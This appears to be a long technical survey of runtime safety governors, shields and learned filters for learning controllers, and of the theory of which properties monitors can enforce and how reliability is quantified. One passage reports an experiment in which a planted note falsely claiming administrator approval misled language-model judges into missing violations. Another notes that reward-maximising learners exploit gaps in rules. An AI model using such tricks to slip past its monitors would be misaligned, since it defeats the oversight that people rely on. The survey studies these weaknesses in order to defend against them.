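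The barrier filter with simulation had the opposite problem in three dimensions. It intervened on practically every step, and PPO agents docked in only about 3 percent of runs under it, however they had trained, although one group had docked in 80 percent of runs without it. For three of the five groups, the average score under the filter was identical to four decimal places, so those agents' commands evidently made no difference. Like the shield that stopped the robot arm in the previous section, this filter produced similar results for every learner because it prevented them from doing the task in nearly every run.

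### How a learner comes to depend on its governor

Suppose the car's network is learning under the barrier filter described earlier, with γ set to 0.5. At 43.3 metres from the obstacle and 20 m/s, the filter allows no command above −4.5 m/s². Whether the network proposes full throttle, coasting or gentle braking, the car brakes at 4.5 m/s². Unless the designers add a penalty, the reward is also the same, so training gives no signal against full throttle and the network may keep proposing it.

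Researchers call this *action aliasing*. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies it in teams of robots that have to cross an arena without colliding. The paper also points out that the training data lacks near-collisions, because the filter keeps the robots away from them, so the policy never learns how to get out of one.

The effect of aliasing depends on the algorithm. SAC estimates the value of each possible action and steers the policy towards the one with the highest estimate, which may be an unsafe command that the filter had always corrected. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) evaluates only actions that the robots carried out. Gadipudi and colleagues used each algorithm to train policies for three simulated robots among four obstacles, and then removed the filter. They also tested the policies on 16 robots without retraining.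 The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision.

| Training | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3 | 100 |
| IQL | 8.0 | 100 |
| SAC with distillation | 0 | 13 |
| IQL with distillation | 0 | 7 |
| Distillation alone | 0 | 2 |

The SAC policy got every robot to its goal in the three-robot test, so it would have scored perfectly if the test had measured only arrivals. IQL did far better with three robots, but its advantage disappeared in the crowd, where situations arose that were missing from both policies' training data.

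*Distillation*, in the last three rows, fills that gap. During training, the program generates states in which robots are about to collide, calculates what the filter would do, and trains the policy to imitate it, all without moving a robot. With distillation, the choice between SAC and IQL made no difference to collisions in the three-robot test and a modest difference in the 16-robot test. Distillation alone was safest with 16 robots, but it only teaches the policy to copy a filtered reference controller, and fewer robots reached their goals.

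Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy that imperfectly copies the filter can overstep the safety margin. If ν is the largest amount by which the policy's commands violate the barrier condition, the margin h never falls below −ν/γ. This holds however long the robots run, because the condition becomes stricter as the margin shrinks. For example, if a robot closes in 0.1 m/s faster than the filter would allow, and γ is 1 per second, it goes at most 10 centimetres past its margin.

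This bound applies to robots whose commands set their velocity directly. In the tests above, the commands set acceleration. The proof for that case needs an extra allowance that can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements instead. They also flew small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

Gadipudi and colleagues' results qualify the earlier finding that penalties reduce dependence on the filter. They tested CBF-RL, which penalises both interventions and moves towards an obstacle. Without the filter, a single robot trained this way collided in at most 4 percent of runs. Three robots with acceleration commands collided in 23 to 67 percent, depending on the number of obstacles and what the robots could sense. With four obstacles, few robots reached their goals even when the filter was on. Gadipudi and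 colleagues explain that every route through a crowd passes close to something, so the penalty discourages all of them. They were comparing CBF-RL with their own method, and other penalties might do better, but a penalty that works for one spacecraft can't be assumed to work for a team.

### Was it the policy or the filter?

A policy with a clean record under a governor may still be unsafe by itself. The most direct test is to turn the governor off in a simulator, as both studies did. Counting interventions takes less effort, and engineers can do it while the machine is in service. In the two-dimensional docking test, PPO agents under the precomputed switch docked at nearly the same rate with and without the penalty (88 and 85 percent). The governor intervened about once per run against the agents with the penalty, and on 242 of 349 steps against those without it.

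A low count is encouraging only for the conditions engineers tested. For example, the policies trained with distillation never collided in the three-robot test but collided in 2 to 13 percent of runs with 16 robots.

The difference matters even if nobody plans to turn the governor off, because the governor's assumptions can fail. On the slippery road from earlier, the car needs 70.7 metres to stop, and the governor brakes too late. A network that has learned to brake at 75 metres stops the car in time, but one that has learned to leave the braking to the governor hits the obstacle, even though both may have had equally clean records on dry roads.

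### The case for training with the filter

If the governor always stays on, it can be reasonable to train the learner with it, even if the learner comes to depend on it somewhat. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig argue for this in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). Adding a filter only after training can degrade performance because the policy never had the chance to learn to work with it.

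The two-dimensional docking results mostly support them. When Hamilton and colleagues turned a governor on for PPO agents that had trained with neither a governor nor a penalty, the agents docked in 49 to 73 percent of runs. Agents that had trained with the same governor, also without a penalty, docked in 85 to 96 percent. When a governor overrides an agent that did not train with it, the agent may end up in a state its training never covered. The results were less consistent for agents that trained with a penalty. Training with the governor raised their docking rate for three of the four governors but lowered it from 91 to 73 percent for the fourth, the switch with simulation.

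A policy that can work without the filter also has practical advantages. A filter for a whole team of robots needs every robot's position and proposed command. Gadipudi and colleagues found that the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision for 20 robots, a third of the available time, while their learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needed no communication.

In a single car, the governor's computing time matters little, so saving a few milliseconds does not justify giving up its guarantee. It makes more sense to train with the governor, penalise interventions or use distillation, and test the resulting agent with and without it. In the docking table, agents trained under the precomputed switch with a penalty come closest to what an engineer would want, with 88 percent success under the governor and 89 percent without it.

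### One learned filter on three policies

In the experiments so far, the learner usually trained alongside its governor. Engineers may also want to add a finished filter to a policy that someone else has already trained. In that case, how the filter was developed matters.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that uses camera images to keep a robot arm safe. Equations for a toppling stack of blocks are hard to write, so the filter uses a *world model*, a neural network that compresses the images and predicts how they will change after an action. A second network recognises failures in the compressed images. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then produces a backup policy and a monitor that estimates whether failure is still avoidable.

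World models can make confident predictions about situations absent from their training data. Seo and colleagues therefore trained five additional networks to predict the next compressed state. If the five predictions differ by more than a calibrated threshold, the filter treats the situation as a failure that it must avoid. An older version of the filter lacks this check.

Seo and colleagues tried the filter on three policies in a simulation where the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Dreamer learns by reinforcement inside a world model. The diffusion policy imitates 200 safe demonstrations and generates actions by turning random noise into them step by step. LOMPO learns by reinforcement from stored data and avoids actions whose effects are uncertain. The table gives percentages of runs.

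| Policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Dreamer | Older | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| Dreamer | Uncertainty-aware | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Diffusion | None | 52 | 44 | 4 |
| Diffusion | Older | 42 | 51 | 7 |
| Diffusion | Uncertainty-aware | 57 | 15 | 28 |
| LOMPO | None | 36 | 63 | 1 |
| LOMPO | Uncertainty-aware | 41 | 26 | 33 |

The uncertainty-aware filter reduced failures by half to two-thirds for all three policies, which is good evidence that its protection carries over between learning algorithms. Its effect on task success varied much more. For Dreamer, failures fell by 21 percentage points and successes rose by 14. For the diffusion policy, failures fell by 29 points but successes rose by only 5, because most of the runs that no longer failed did not finish the task either. LOMPO showed the same pattern as the diffusion policy,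 and the filter overrode it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the other two.

This ranking can change with the test conditions. When the blocks varied in size, weight and friction, the filter raised the diffusion policy's success rate from 17 to 38 percent, while unfinished runs rose only from 25 to 31 percent.

The older filter helped Dreamer but made the diffusion policy worse. A likely reason is that all 3,000 runs in the filter's training data came from the Dreamer policy. Without a filter, the world model's average error was 59 on Dreamer's runs and 90 on the diffusion policy's. The diffusion policy apparently moved the arm into situations where the model's predictions were poor, and the older filter could not detect poor predictions.

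Neither filter uses the internals of the policy it supervises as input, so both are algorithm-agnostic in that sense. However, a filter trained on one policy's behaviour can still depend on that policy through its data. The stopping-distance formula doesn't have this weakness because it is based on the car's braking performance rather than on driving data.

Seo and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. Their calibration limits how often the filter wrongly flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often the robot fails. Even with the better filter, 15 to 26 percent of runs in the table failed.

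### A human operator, a good policy and a bad one

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the older filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They used it on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Their training data included 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills, and covered more varied behaviour than Seo and colleagues' block data.

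Nakamura and colleagues first put a person in control. When the operator grabbed the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement and the sweets stayed inside. It slowed the operator when they swung the bag from side to side, and did not intervene when they lifted it by the open end. The researchers present this as a demonstration, without counting runs.

They then tried the same filter on two diffusion policies, running each 15 times with the filter and 15 times without. The good policy was trained on demonstrations by people who gripped the bag in the middle. It spilled one sweet in its 15 runs, and the filter did not interfere with it. The bad policy was trained on demonstrations by people who lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, so the demonstrations looked successful but taught a dangerous grip.

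The filter reduced the number of runs in which the bad policy spilled anything by 63.6 percent, which is consistent with a drop from eleven runs to four. It also made the spills smaller. The bad policy alone often emptied about 85 percent of the bag, but with the filter it lost less than 5 percent in all but one of the runs with a spill. The same filter worked with a person and two very different policies, but the combined system was still much safer with the good policy than with the bad one. With only 15 runs per case, the exact percentages are uncertain.

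Seo and colleagues also tested both filters on human commands, in a game where the robot pulls blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of commands that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82 percent of the replays with the older filter and 8 percent with the uncertainty-aware one. Replays are a hard test in one respect, because the recorded commands don't adapt after the filter has changed the robot's position, but a real operator might find new ways to fail.

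### Learners that keep changing in service

An agent's policy keeps changing while it trains under a governor. Gadipudi and colleagues still recorded no collisions in any training run of their own method. The action governor described earlier also covers machines that keep learning in service, because its proof holds whichever version of the learner issues a command.

Letting the learner also update the governor's model of the machine would affect the proof. Suppose the car's software re-estimates its braking strength from recent driving and wrongly raises the figure from 6 to 8 m/s². The governor now calculates that the car can stop from 20 m/s in 25 metres instead of 33.3, so it intervenes too late whatever the network outputs. Such an update needs its own verification, or at least a limit on how far it can relax the original safe set.

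Another concern is that a network can gradually come to depend on the governor. A network that retrains every night on driving data from a governed car learns from records in which the governor has already corrected the worst commands. It may rely on the governor more and more while its safety record stays perfect. Pre-release tests that run each new version only with the governor on would not detect this dependence. Running the same tests in a simulator with the governor off would reveal it, as would a rising intervention count in service.

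A learned filter can also become outdated. If it was trained on the behaviour of last month's policy, this month's policy may take the machine into situations the filter predicts poorly, as the diffusion policy did with the older filter. Nightly updates might add up to a change as large as the switch to the diffusion policy, but less obvious because nobody decided to make it.

### Guardrails for generative AI agents

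Some developers now use language models to choose actions as well as to write text. Guardrails for these models usually block outputs they classify as harmful. This leaves the system doing nothing, which does not keep a car moving at 20 m/s safe.

*From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, instead treats the model as a primary controller. Its guardrail predicts the consequences of a proposed action and replaces a risky one with a safer one, and the same guardrail can be used with different models. In simulated driving, it steered language-model agents away from collisions while preserving task performance. Because the guardrail is learned, its success with one model is evidence that it will work with another only if its training covered the situations that the other model creates.

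### What to test again after changing the learner

A team that replaces PPO with SAC can keep the safe set, the backup controller and the proof if all three were derived from the machine's physics. The team has to remeasure how many tasks the machine completes under the governor, how often the governor intervenes, and what the new policy does without the governor. If the monitor was trained on runs of the old policy, the team also needs runs of the new policy to check the monitor's predictions.

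These tests are needed even when the algorithm stays the same. Hamilton and colleagues found that whether an agent became dependent on its governor could vary with the random seed, so even routine retraining can change how the policy behaves without one.

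## Which safety properties can be guaranteed without knowing the algorithm?

A team that swaps one learning algorithm for another can keep its governor's proof, but the proof covers only certain kinds of requirement. For example, a governor can guarantee that a car never hits an obstacle, as long as the governor's model holds, but it can't guarantee that the car ever reaches its destination. This limit comes from what a monitor can observe and when it has to act, so it applies to every primary controller.

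### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call "something bad never happens" a *safety property* and "something good eventually happens" a *liveness property*. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define both in terms of runs, where a run is a sequence of actions that may end or go on forever:

- A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
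- A requirement is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it.

"Never hit an obstacle" is a safety property because good driving after a collision can't undo the violation. "Eventually arrive" is a liveness property because a car still on the road could still arrive, so no finite record is enough to establish a violation. "Arrive within an hour" is a safety property because a car that hasn't arrived after 60 minutes has permanently violated it. "Arrive without hitting anything" combines a safety property with a liveness property.

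Other requirements fall outside this scheme because they compare runs with each other. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of secrecy, because whether a program leaks information in one run depends on what it would have done in others. Similarly, a monitor that observes one drive at a time can't enforce a requirement that a car brake equally early for people in dark and light clothing.

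### What halting can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor observes only one run, so it can't enforce a requirement that compares runs. It also can't observe future steps, so it must halt the program if the run so far violates the requirement, even though a later step might have repaired the violation. Finally, it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any requirement that fits these three restrictions is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument doesn't depend on how the program chooses its steps.

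Halting a program can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. Time keeps passing after a monitor halts the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Halting would work if the rule counted program steps instead, because a halted program takes no more steps. Similarly, a car can keep moving after a monitor halts its neural network.

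### What altering actions adds

Ligatti and colleagues analysed a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can hold back a doubtful action while the program carries on as if the action had taken effect, then release it once the whole sequence turns out to be valid.

Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A halting monitor can't enforce this, because a run that has just reached the payment violates the rule but can still be repaired by a later confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both. It holds the payment indefinitely if the confirmation never comes.

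Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every *renewal property* that a computer can check on finite runs and that a program satisfies by doing nothing. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

The method works only if the monitor can postpone an action. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't hold back an email until it has seen the reply. Nor can it postpone an action whose effect depends on its timing. The method therefore doesn't suit a braking command, because a one-second delay changes the command's effect and braking can't be undone.

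Ray's 2026 preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* examines which requirements a runtime gate can enforce on language-model agents whose actions, such as sending emails and transferring money, are irreversible. The gate must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect, and must leave every compliant run unchanged. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only requirements that are safety properties, and only if it can compute whether the run so far is still acceptable. The payment rule can no longer be enforced, because the gate can't retract a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would change compliant runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

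In Ray's theorem, replacing actions instead of blocking them doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable requirements, though it can make the agent more useful. The theorem assumes that a blocked action has no effect. This holds for an unsent email, but a car whose control action is blocked may keep coasting towards a wall. The governor of a moving machine therefore has to find a safe replacement action in time.

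### A shield worked out by hand

Shields do this by planning ahead. Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to machines that learn by trial and error. Shielding treats safety as a game in which the environment may make any move that a model permits, and the machine wins if it never breaks the rule. The *winning region*, every state from which the machine can be sure of winning, is the game's version of the safe set.

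A robot and a forklift in a narrow corridor illustrate the calculation. The corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Cell 1 is a dead end, and cell 2 opens onto a bay that is too small for the forklift. On each turn, the robot stays or moves one cell, and it can enter the bay only from cell 2. The forklift then stays or moves one cell to the left. The rule is that the two must never occupy the same cell.

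The pair (1, 3) means that the robot is in cell 1 and the forklift is in cell 3. The robot can be in six places and the forklift in five, so there are 30 such pairs.

1. Mark the five pairs in which both are in the same cell.
2. Mark any pair from which every robot move could lead to a marked pair. This adds (1, 2): if the robot stays, the forklift can drive into it, and if the robot moves right, it hits the forklift.
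3. Repeat. This adds (1, 3), since staying could lead to (1, 2) and moving right could lead to a collision in cell 2.
4. Repeat again. Nothing changes, because from (1, 4) the robot can move to cell 2 and then into the bay before the forklift gets there.

The 23 unmarked pairs are the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every move the forklift could then make leads to one of these pairs.

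| Robot | Forklift | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | Cell 5 | Stay, left, right, bay | None |
| Cell 2 | Cell 4 | Stay, bay | Left, right |
| Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Bay | Stay, left, right |
| Cell 1 | Cell 5 | Stay, right | None |
| Cell 1 | Cell 4 | Right | Stay |
| Cell 1 | Cell 3 | None | Stay, right |

When the forklift is in cell 4, the shield stops the robot from moving left into the dead end, even though the forklift would need three more moves to hit it there. Könighofer and colleagues point out that enforcement methods for ordinary software usually intervene only when the recorded run is about to break the rule, which can be too late for a learning machine. In the corridor, a monitor using such a method would intervene at (1, 2), where no action can prevent the collision.

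The calculation used only the rule and the forklift's possible moves, so it required no knowledge of the robot's controller. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this holds for shields in general. They also prove that a shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation of the rule whatever the learner did.

One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach its capacity of 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. With the shield, the learning algorithms Q-learning and SARSA both found an optimal policy considerably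 faster than without it.

A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works on a policy that no longer learns. With either method, the environment and the shield together behave like a new environment, so an algorithm proven to converge in ordinary environments still converges, provided that the learner can observe the shield's internal state where it matters and the replacement rule stays the same over time.

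Machines with continuous speeds and positions are harder. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing the least restrictive enforcer for them is undecidable in general, meaning no program can do it in every case. Engineers therefore accept governors that block some safe actions.

### Where the guarantee stops

The corridor shield is correct for any robot controller, but it is easy to construct cases in which the robot still does harm.

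Suppose a person is standing in the bay. The rule covers only the forklift, so when the forklift reaches cell 3, the shield permits only entering the bay. Even if the controller has learned to avoid people, the shield will override it and drive the robot into the person. Schneider describes a similar gap in software. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if engineers have identified every way the program can send a message. If they miss one, the program can still use it to send messages after reading a file, even though the monitor enforces the rule as written.

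A wrong measurement defeats the shield in a different way. If a camera places the forklift in cell 5 when it is really in cell 4, the shield allows the robot to move left. The forklift advances to cell 3, and the robot has no certain escape. This matters most when the robot's controller uses the same camera, because a corridor that looks empty makes the controller more likely to choose the dead end just when the shield wrongly allows it. With a separate laser scanner, the shield and the controller would not share the same error, provided that whatever blinds the camera doesn't also affect the scanner.

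The robot may also start in a state with no safe action, for example if someone switches it on in cell 1 with the forklift in cell 3. The proof does not cover this case and the list of allowed actions is empty, but the robot still has to do something. Suppose the forklift moves on half of its turns. Moving right, towards the forklift, gives the robot an even chance of reaching the bay. Waiting one turn first reduces this to one in four, and waiting forever ends in a collision. Könighofer and colleagues describe *probabilistic shields*, which calculate such chances and block actions whose chance falls below an absolute or relative threshold. These shields need a model of how likely each event is, and they replace the guarantee with a probability.

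Other agents can break the assumptions too. With the forklift in cell 4, the shield lets the robot wait in cell 2, because a forklift that moves one cell per turn can't reach it. If the forklift moves two cells, it hits the robot. What the shield does after a near miss depends on its design. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the machine wins the game once the environment departs from the model, because the proof has to hold only in environments that fit the model. A shield built exactly this way would then allow every action, so engineers should make such a departure trigger a fallback instead.

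Rules can also conflict. Schneider shows that several halting monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, since a halted program breaks none of them, but this doesn't carry over to a moving car. Suppose one safety filter keeps the car from hitting an obstacle by braking at up to 6 m/s², and another forbids braking harder than 4 m/s² because a lorry is close behind. At 20 m/s, ignoring brake delay, the first filter doesn't act until the obstacle is 33.3 metres away, but stopping at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres. Between those distances, the car can obey either rule alone, but no command satisfies both over the whole stop.

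Engineers can prevent this by computing one safe set from both rules, which makes the governor act at 50 metres. But if a crate falls onto the road 40 metres ahead, no action can satisfy both rules. Ligatti and colleagues prove that no monitor can enforce a requirement that no run satisfies, so somebody has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

### Why perception is different

A governor can treat a steering network as a black box because it can replace the network's outputs before they take effect.

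The output of a perception network is a claim about the world. To check the claim "there is nobody on the crossing", the governor needs another way to observe the crossing. It also has no safe output to substitute, since assuming that someone is always there would keep the car from moving. The safety proof assumes that the machine is in the safe set, and the governor relies on the perception network to determine whether it is. If the network is wrong about this, the proof's later steps are still valid but don't apply to the machine's actual state.

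Experiments can easily hide this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a network to steer a submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* using only the pixels on the screen. Their shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shield never let the network break either rule, and the network learned as well as it did without the shield. But the shield took the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game's simulator. A real submarine would need sensors for these, and if a neural network estimated them from images, the shield would act on any errors in the estimates.

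Engineers can allow for a limited error. If the measured distance to an obstacle never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 metres, moving the car's trigger from 37.3 to 42.3 metres restores the guarantee. When a neural network estimates the distance, however, the 5-metre limit applies only to that network under particular conditions, and retraining may invalidate it. The limit also does not cover pedestrians whom the network fails to detect.

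Zheng and colleagues therefore want perception components to output a label such as "pedestrian" together with an uncertainty estimate, the time and place for which the label is valid, and the conditions under which it is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, the component should report "unknown". The governor can act on this information, but it still depends on the component to detect its own failures.

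Ray finds the same division in software agents. A gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers exactly, by adding up the amounts. Enforcing a ban on emailing personal data to strangers requires judging what a text contains, and developers use another language model as the judge. To test how easily such judges can be misled, Ray added a short note to the text they saw, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, but left the action itself unchanged. For 8 of 11 judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

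Better use of a judge's scores can help only up to a point. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result, shows that with any given information, each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, which no combination of thresholds can lower. In Ray's tests, one small judge cut successful attacks on an agent from 4.7 to 0.4 percent of runs, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 percent.

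### Is it enough to bound behaviour?

Some engineers conclude that a governor makes assurance of the learned controller unnecessary. They argue that a car can injure someone only through its motors, brakes and steering, so checking the physical consequences of each command is enough. The governor can also be small. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the computation needed to construct a shield depends on the rule and an abstract model of the environment, and that details irrelevant to the rule do not add to it. On this view, money spent on explaining the network would be better spent on brakes, sensors and the environment model.

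One objection is that the governor itself relies on a learned component for perception. Another is that people buy a car to get somewhere, and no governor can guarantee arrival because it is a liveness property. A car that stops safely in a tunnel whenever its network's output is unreliable may also create new dangers for others. Finally, a learner that maximises a reward will exploit whatever the rules fail to forbid, so gaps in the specification matter more when the learner is more capable.

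Interventions also change the primary controller's later behaviour. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without intervention, but after a blocked action, one stops and the other tries a new violation. Logs from runs without intervention therefore can't be used to predict how much intervention each system will need. In 389 pairs of test runs with one of Ray's gates, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it. This is a poor result for a safety device, although some of it may be chance if the agent's behaviour varied between runs.

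The case for bounding behaviour is strong for a water tank with a reliable level gauge and four written rules, but much weaker for a car that detects pedestrians with a neural network. Applying the car's collision rule doesn't require knowing how the steering network works, but every learned component that the monitor relies on needs its own evidence of reliability. Assuring the components separately isn't enough either. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the whole system will stay within its limits or fail safely.

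### Verified gatekeepers for any AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from single machines to AI systems in general. It proposes three components: a world model of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification stating which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. A gatekeeper built from these components could check an untrusted AI's actions and allow only those with such a proof.

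The main objection is that adequate world models are out of reach. The corridor's rules fit into a paragraph, but nobody can write down how a city street behaves, let alone how people will react to an email. A proof based on an inadequate model would guarantee little about the world and might create false confidence. Methods with strict guarantees do tend to assume that an adequate model is available. For instance, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) guarantees safety during both training and use, provided the safety-relevant dynamics are known. For unknown dynamics, *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2025) uses violations caught by a monitor to retrain both the controller and the function meant to certify it. The paper reports higher safety rates on two control tasks, which is useful experimental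 evidence but not a proof.

Defenders can reply that a world model only has to include every possible event that is relevant to the rule. The water-tank model, for example, contains upper and lower limits on the flow but no fluid dynamics. Alshiekh and colleagues add that some model of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the situation. Omitting that model from the design only leaves it implicit in the training data or in an engineer's intuition.

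This works well for tanks and corridors, but in open surroundings a cautious model can be too restrictive to use. If the model assumes that any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, a car with the brakes described earlier can travel at no more than about 35 km/h when the person is 10 metres ahead, and 14 km/h at 2 metres. It would have to slow almost to a standstill to pass anyone on the pavement. A model that excludes sudden steps into the road permits normal driving, but its guarantee then fails in the cases that cause accidents, when someone does step out.

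By 2026, researchers had built many software-agent guardrails that Ray counts as instances of this programme. Each has a language for writing rules and a program that checks actions against them. Researchers report measured violation rates for each, but these measurements fall short of a proof about the world. Zheng and colleagues, writing about vehicles and robots in the same year, say that writing specifications and making abstract models accurate are still open research problems.

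Even the rules can be too complicated to analyse. Ray proves that if a rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero, no program can always tell whether a set of rules forbids anything. A program can always tell for a restricted language whose counters only go up. That language can express spending limits and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission", but a fallible judge must still decide whether an email contains personal data.

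## Can a failure probability be put on a monitored system?

A governor's proof holds only as long as its assumptions do, but many safety requirements set a maximum failure rate, such as commercial aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show that a system meets such a requirement, engineers have to estimate how likely it is that one of the assumptions is wrong.

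### Why testing is not enough

If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To rule out a rate of λ with 95 percent confidence, the test must be long enough that a machine with that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. This requires t = ln 20/λ, or about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

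Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A test that can distinguish it from a system ten times as likely to fail takes 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) with 10 copies, and 342 years with 10,000.

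In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate the chance that a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure will survive another t hours. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, the chance is t₀/(t₀ + t). A billion failure-free hours therefore give only a 50% chance of another billion, and 1,000 failure-free hours give about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion more.

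Changing a program restarts the count of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can add a new fault, and that engineers can regain confidence only by running the program for a long time again. Retraining a network makes this problem worse because it can change every parameter. Suppose a million cars share a network that retrains every night, and each car drives for an hour a day. Each version drives for a million hours before it is replaced. If it never fails, those hours support a claim of at most 3 failures per million hours, 3,000 times the aviation limit.

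A record of successful training would give the team only limited assurance about the next version. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for development methods in which, after n successes in n attempts, the next attempt succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a year of successful nightly updates, the next version would still have a 1 in 367 chance of missing the requirement. The team would also have to know that the previous 365 versions had met it, which no feasible test can show.

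Simulation makes long tests cheaper, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the simulator and the program that judges the results then become more important. The delivery robot described earlier, for example, kept within its limit in an idealised simulation but not in the first physical tests.

### A complex channel and a simple one

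A governor may allow a stronger claim about failure probability than testing the whole system would. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this argument from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is simple and hard-wired.

Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. A *demand* is an occasion on which at least one of them has to act. Channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p_A. Channel B is *perfect* if it would never fail on any demand, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

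1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect channel B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Knowing that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand.

Therefore

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 1 in 10,000 and p_B is 1 in 1,000, the bound is 1 in 10 million. Testing can support the figure for p_A, since about 30,000 demands without a failure establish it with 95 percent confidence. The figure for p_B has to come from proofs, reviews and tests of a very simple design. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

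In a car, the learned controller would be channel A and the governor channel B. After retraining the network, the team only has to estimate p_A again, provided the governor does not depend on the network. A team that claims nothing about its network has to set p_A to 1, which raises the bound from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. This increase quantifies Hobbs and colleagues' point that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller.

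The bound combines a 999 in 1,000 chance that the governor has no flaw, in which case the system never fails in this way, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has one. If it does, every car with the same governor may fail as often as its network does.

### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

The same multiplication can give too low a figure for two channels that each fail occasionally, because the same demands may be hard for both. Suppose 1 percent of demands occur in heavy rain, and each channel fails on 10 percent of those and on no others. Each then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million. But even if the channels fail independently of each other in the rain, both fail on 1 percent of the heavy-rain demands. That is 1 in 10,000 of all demands, or 100 times the product.

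The probability that both channels fail is generally the product of their failure probabilities plus the covariance of their difficulty, which measures how much the same demands tend to be hard for both. Reasoning about perfection avoids the covariance term because perfection is a property of the whole channel and does not vary from one demand to the next.

Engineers also can't test for long enough to confirm that program versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate of joint failures were once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs and found that joint failures were much more common than independence would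 predict.

### Shared sensors and shared mistakes

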